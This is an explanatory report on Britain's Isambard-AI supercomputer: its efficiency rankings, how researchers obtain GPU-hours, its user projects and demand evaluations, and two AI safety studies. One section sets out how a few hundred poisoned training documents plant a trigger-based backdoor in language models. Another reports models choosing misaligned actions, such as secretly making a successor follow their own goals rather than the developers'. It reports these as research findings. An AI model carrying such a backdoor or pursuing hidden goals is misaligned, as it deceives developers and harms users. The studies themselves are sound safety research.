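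The best-known claims about energy efficiency concern phase 1 alone. The Green500 ranks the same supercomputers by how many calculations they do per watt. Phase 1 entered the list in mid-2024 in second place, with 68.8 gigaflops (billion calculations a second) per watt. It was fourth in the Green500 (2026) list published in June. The university's retrospective describes Isambard-AI as "11th fastest in the world, 4th greenest", but the speed rank is for the full machine and the efficiency rank is for phase 1, which has 3% as many chips.

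Even for phase 1, the score came from a run tuned to save power:

| Phase 1 test | Speed | Power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest run | 7.42 petaflops | 117.1 kW | 63.4 gigaflops per watt |
| Power-saving run | 5.67 petaflops | 82.4 kW | 68.8 gigaflops per watt |

The Green500's rules allow such runs. The TOP500 entry for the full machine gives no power figure, so the machine cannot be ranked for efficiency. If each of its superchips drew as much power as those in phase 1's fastest run, it would deliver about 62 gigaflops per watt. The true figure may be lower, because efficiency tends to fall slightly as systems grow.

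### Next to the largest AI data centres

Isambard-AI is small by the standards of the companies that build the most advanced models. By late 2026 the largest AI data centres had around a gigawatt of power, about 200 times Isambard-AI's 5 megawatts.

Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at one data centre in Tennessee, 40 times as many as Bristol has. McIntosh-Smith told Olson that people could still build something "good enough" on a smaller machine. The Bristol team wants to put a successor in the field opposite and has secured 50 megawatts of power for it, ten times as much as for the current machine. The successor would still have only about a twentieth of the power of the largest sites.

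## Who has used it, and how much has gone to AI safety research

By August 2026 about 4,000 people had used Isambard-AI for around 1,000 projects, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The university describes ten of these projects, and two are AI safety studies in which AISI staff took part. Even if all the main experiments in both studies had run in Bristol, they would have used only about 0.6% of the GPU-hours the machine can supply in a year. AISI may have used the machine for other work, but neither the two papers nor the university's accounts of the first year give AISI's total use.

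### How researchers get time

UKRI awards time in GPU-hours. If every chip ran all year without a break, the full machine would supply:

5,448 × 24 × 365 = 47.7 million GPU-hours

Newcomers usually start with the Gateway route, which is open to British academics, companies and other organisations, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. (Zenith is a Cambridge machine that has replaced Dawn on the government's list.) The route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, to be used within three months, but no funding. That is less than two hours on all of Isambard-AI, or four or five GPUs running continuously for the three months. It is enough to test code before applying for more time, but not to train a large model.

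Small and medium-sized organisations can also apply for Rapid Access, which supports AI products that are not yet on the market. Rapid Access projects can use up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to the University of Cambridge. Projects on every route must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

These two routes have no closing date, but others are open only for a limited time. The government's *AI Research Resource* (2025) page announced an Innovator route on 7 November 2025, and applications closed in January 2026. An open access call for AI closed on 17 July 2026, according to a later version of the page, *AI Research Resource* (2026).

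Some of the full machine's first users came through a pilot call from the Sovereign AI Unit, a government team that supports British AI capability. The call closed on 7 July 2025, ten days before the formal launch. Applicants had to show that they had already done advanced AI research on GPUs and that they lacked compute rather than expertise. These requirements suited a machine that was still in testing, but they favoured established teams. The 2023 review had called for exploratory compute for every AI researcher in the country. UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* was open to more people, inviting researchers and innovators across the UK to ask for early access.

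Start-ups can now also get computing time, along with investment, from Sovereign AI's venture fund, Salmon reports. One of them, the medical AI company Prima Mente, received a million GPU-hours, equal to 100 full Gateway awards.

| Award or project | GPU-hours | Equivalent time on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway award (maximum) | 10,000 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Rapid Access award (maximum) | 20,000 | 3 hours 40 minutes |
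| FinText, financial forecasting | 50,000 | 9 hours |
| First-person video, Bristol | 180,000 | 33 hours |
| UK-LLM, British languages | Over 500,000 | Nearly 4 days |
| Prima Mente, dementia | 1 million | About 8 days |

The number of projects is therefore a poor guide to who gets the machine's time. Even if a thousand Gateway projects each used their full award, they would take up only a fifth of a year's capacity.

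### From Welsh to dementia

UK-LLM, which began as BritLLM, was among the first users of phase 1. Pontus Stenetorp of University College London leads the project, which works with partners such as Bangor University to build language models from scratch for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. The University of Bristol reports that the team was queuing for time before the official opening. The team also works on English case law and is studying how far language models generalise from their training data rather than memorise it.

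Phase 1's 168 chips could supply only about 4,000 GPU-hours a day across all users. UK-LLM's half a million GPU-hours would have taken all of those chips four months, so the team probably used most of its hours on the full machine.

Dima Damen's group at Bristol has used 180,000 GPU-hours to train models on thousands of hours of video filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. The group wants to build software that follows how a person does a task, including how their hands grip, and could prompt someone with dementia who forgets the next step. FinText, from Manchester and University College London, used far fewer GPU-hours. Its researchers built more than 600 forecasting models on financial data from 94 countries and found that they predicted such data better than general-purpose forecasting models.

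Some useful projects need very little computing time. David Topping's team at Manchester adapted an Nvidia weather model to map air pollution across the UK in two days on eight GPUs. That is 384 GPU-hours, equivalent to using the whole machine for about four minutes.

Prima Mente, at the other end of the scale, is developing models that detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of brain cells in the blood, and works with a network of 20 NHS trusts. The university says the company used Isambard-AI to train its second model, the 100-billion-parameter Pleiades 2, on 80 trillion tokens (small units of data). These figures do not fit an award of a million GPU-hours. By the rule of thumb for training runs, a model that used all its parameters on all that data would need about 48 trillion trillion calculations. A million GPU-hours could supply about 7 trillion trillion, even if every chip ran constantly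 at its full 8-bit speed of 2 petaflops. Either the model uses a small fraction of its parameters at a time, or the company trained it on less data or used other computers as well.

### Benefits and demand

The London Economics evaluation of the AIRR, published in November 2026, also looked at who used Isambard-AI and Dawn. Salmon reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the time and resources spent getting access. About two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

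Two-fifths is a high share for such a young service, but it is based on users' own judgement. People who have received free computing time have a reason to speak well of it, and they cannot know what they would have achieved without it. Salmon does not say how many people answered. A companion report gives a central estimate of £6 returned for every £1 of public money, but that figure covers Britain's AI compute investments in general, so it is weak evidence about the Bristol machine.

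London Economics also found that capacity had been sufficient to meet demand, whereas the University of Bristol said in its anniversary accounts that every call for access to Isambard-AI had been oversubscribed. Both can be true, because a call is oversubscribed when applicants ask for more than it offers, and UKRI can offer less than the machine could supply. The two also cover different periods, since the evaluation covers the early phase and cites a world ranking from November 2025, while Bristol was writing in mid-2026, after the Innovator route and the large awards to start-ups. London Economics warned that demand was already starting to look "constrained by system capacity", mainly because of allocations through Sovereign AI.

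Demand is likely to grow further. The Bristol team is preparing an inference service, which will run trained models for a wide range of users, including people who don't want to train their own. If the service runs on the existing chips, fewer will be left for training.

A forecast by the consultancy Technopolis, also for the government, is harder to use. According to Salmon, it puts current demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year and estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced compute. If both figures describe British demand in GPU-hours, the national facilities must supply at least 5 billion hours a year, 100 times the maximum output of Isambard-AI. No British public facility is close to that size, so the two figures must measure different things.

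### How many documents it takes to corrupt a model

AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, studied data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in the text that a model learns from. The danger is that this can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They used a harmless backdoor that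 made a model produce gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the team poisoned the much smaller datasets used to fine-tune finished models.

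This is a serious result for AI developers, because an attacker is much more likely to be able to publish a few hundred web pages than to control a thousandth of the internet. But the researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give their models before release, and in a smaller experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. A backdoor that made an AI agent carry out a complicated harmful task might also need more documents than one that only makes a model produce gibberish.

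The University of Bristol presents this as a study done on Isambard-AI, but in the paper Souly and colleagues only thank the Isambard-AI team for computing resources, without saying which experiments ran there. They ran one set of experiments on Baskerville, a supercomputer at the University of Birmingham, and another through OpenAI's commercial service. Javier Rando, who worked at Anthropic, designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two colleagues there, so it may well have run on Anthropic's own computers.

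### Whether stories about AI change how it behaves

Geodesic Research, a small group in Cambridge, studied whether a language model learns to misbehave from training text about misbehaving AI systems. Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive their makers or seize power. A model that then learns it is an AI might apply these descriptions to itself.

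In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of artificial news articles, research papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the training data. The AI characters behaved well under pressure in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

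The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action, the one that went against its developers' intentions. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in the middle column but not those in the right-hand column.

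| Training data | Scenarios covered by the documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and a larger effect than removing the subject altogether. The result on new scenarios matters most, because it shows that the models had not just memorised the right answers. The benefit lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But average scores on general ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

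The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Bad examples made no difference on new scenarios, and after the later training, the model that had read them throughout behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The harm persisted only when the team added the bad examples near the end of the first stage of training. The university's summary, that bad role models produced deception and power-seeking, is therefore too simple. Its statement that 0.1% of good data had a strong effect is fair, because the team got most of the benefit by adding that much at the very end.

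Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. The models were too small to work as agents, and the team did not have the resources to repeat its training runs to see how much the results varied by chance. It is still unknown what a much larger model would do with real tools and a real opportunity to deceive someone.

Tice and colleagues thank the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for access to the machine, but they also thank Cambridge Inference and Lindley Lentati for support with compute. Geodesic ran the project and one of the six authors worked at AISI, although the university calls this an AISI project as well.

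### How much time AISI has had

The two studies together needed an estimated 280,000 GPU-hours, or just over two days' use of the whole machine. Prima Mente's award alone was more than three times as large. Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 GPU-hours for each full training run. They started one of their four main models from an existing one, so the other three would have taken about 60,000. Souly and colleagues give no figure, but by the same rule of thumb as before, and at the speed of Geodesic's runs, their 72 models would have taken about 220,000.

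This estimate leaves out smaller experiments and the work of writing the artificial documents, and it covers only two studies, not all the safety research on the machine. But it shows that valuable safety research can take little computing time. Isambard-AI could support dozens of studies like these every year using only a modest part of its time.

The papers show that AISI researchers have used the machine, but not that they received the priority access promised in 2023. Until the full machine began operating in 2025, priority could have applied only to phase 1's 168 chips. An MP's question about the AIRR in April 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was about the machines' capacity, not who had used it. The university or DSIT could settle whether AISI received priority by publishing the hours each organisation has received.

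The evaluation might also have helped show how much use went to AI safety research. Stotles' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* records that the government wanted the evaluators to examine whether the AIRR had contributed to safer AI, among other aims. Salmon's account of the findings covers innovation, skills and partnerships, but not safety.

### Growth and sovereignty

At the 2023 summit, ministers presented the machine mainly as a tool for safety, but they had stopped doing so by the time it fully opened in July 2025. On launch day, the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* called the AIRR crucial to its growth agenda. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, published the same month, devotes a chapter to "sovereign, secure and sustainable capability". In 2026, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants*,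 the AI minister told a conference in Bristol that the machine was part of a national effort to spread the opportunities of AI across the economy.

Sovereignty here means being able to build and run AI without needing another country's permission. The case for it became much stronger in June 2026, when the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models, according to Olson. McIntosh-Smith has since argued that governments and businesses that rely on such models for something critical are seriously vulnerable. Medical projects add a more practical reason, because hospitals are more willing to share patient data if it stays on a public machine in Britain.

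If American companies cut off access to their models, British researchers could keep training and running their own on Isambard-AI, but they would still need American chips to replace or expand it.

In the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*, McIntosh-Smith still names safety alongside health care, climate science and farming. The change in emphasis does not prove that safety researchers received less time, and both studies the university promotes came out after the change. However, start-ups with awards of a million hours now compete for the same chips, so a promise of priority with no stated amount is worth less than when the machine had time to spare.
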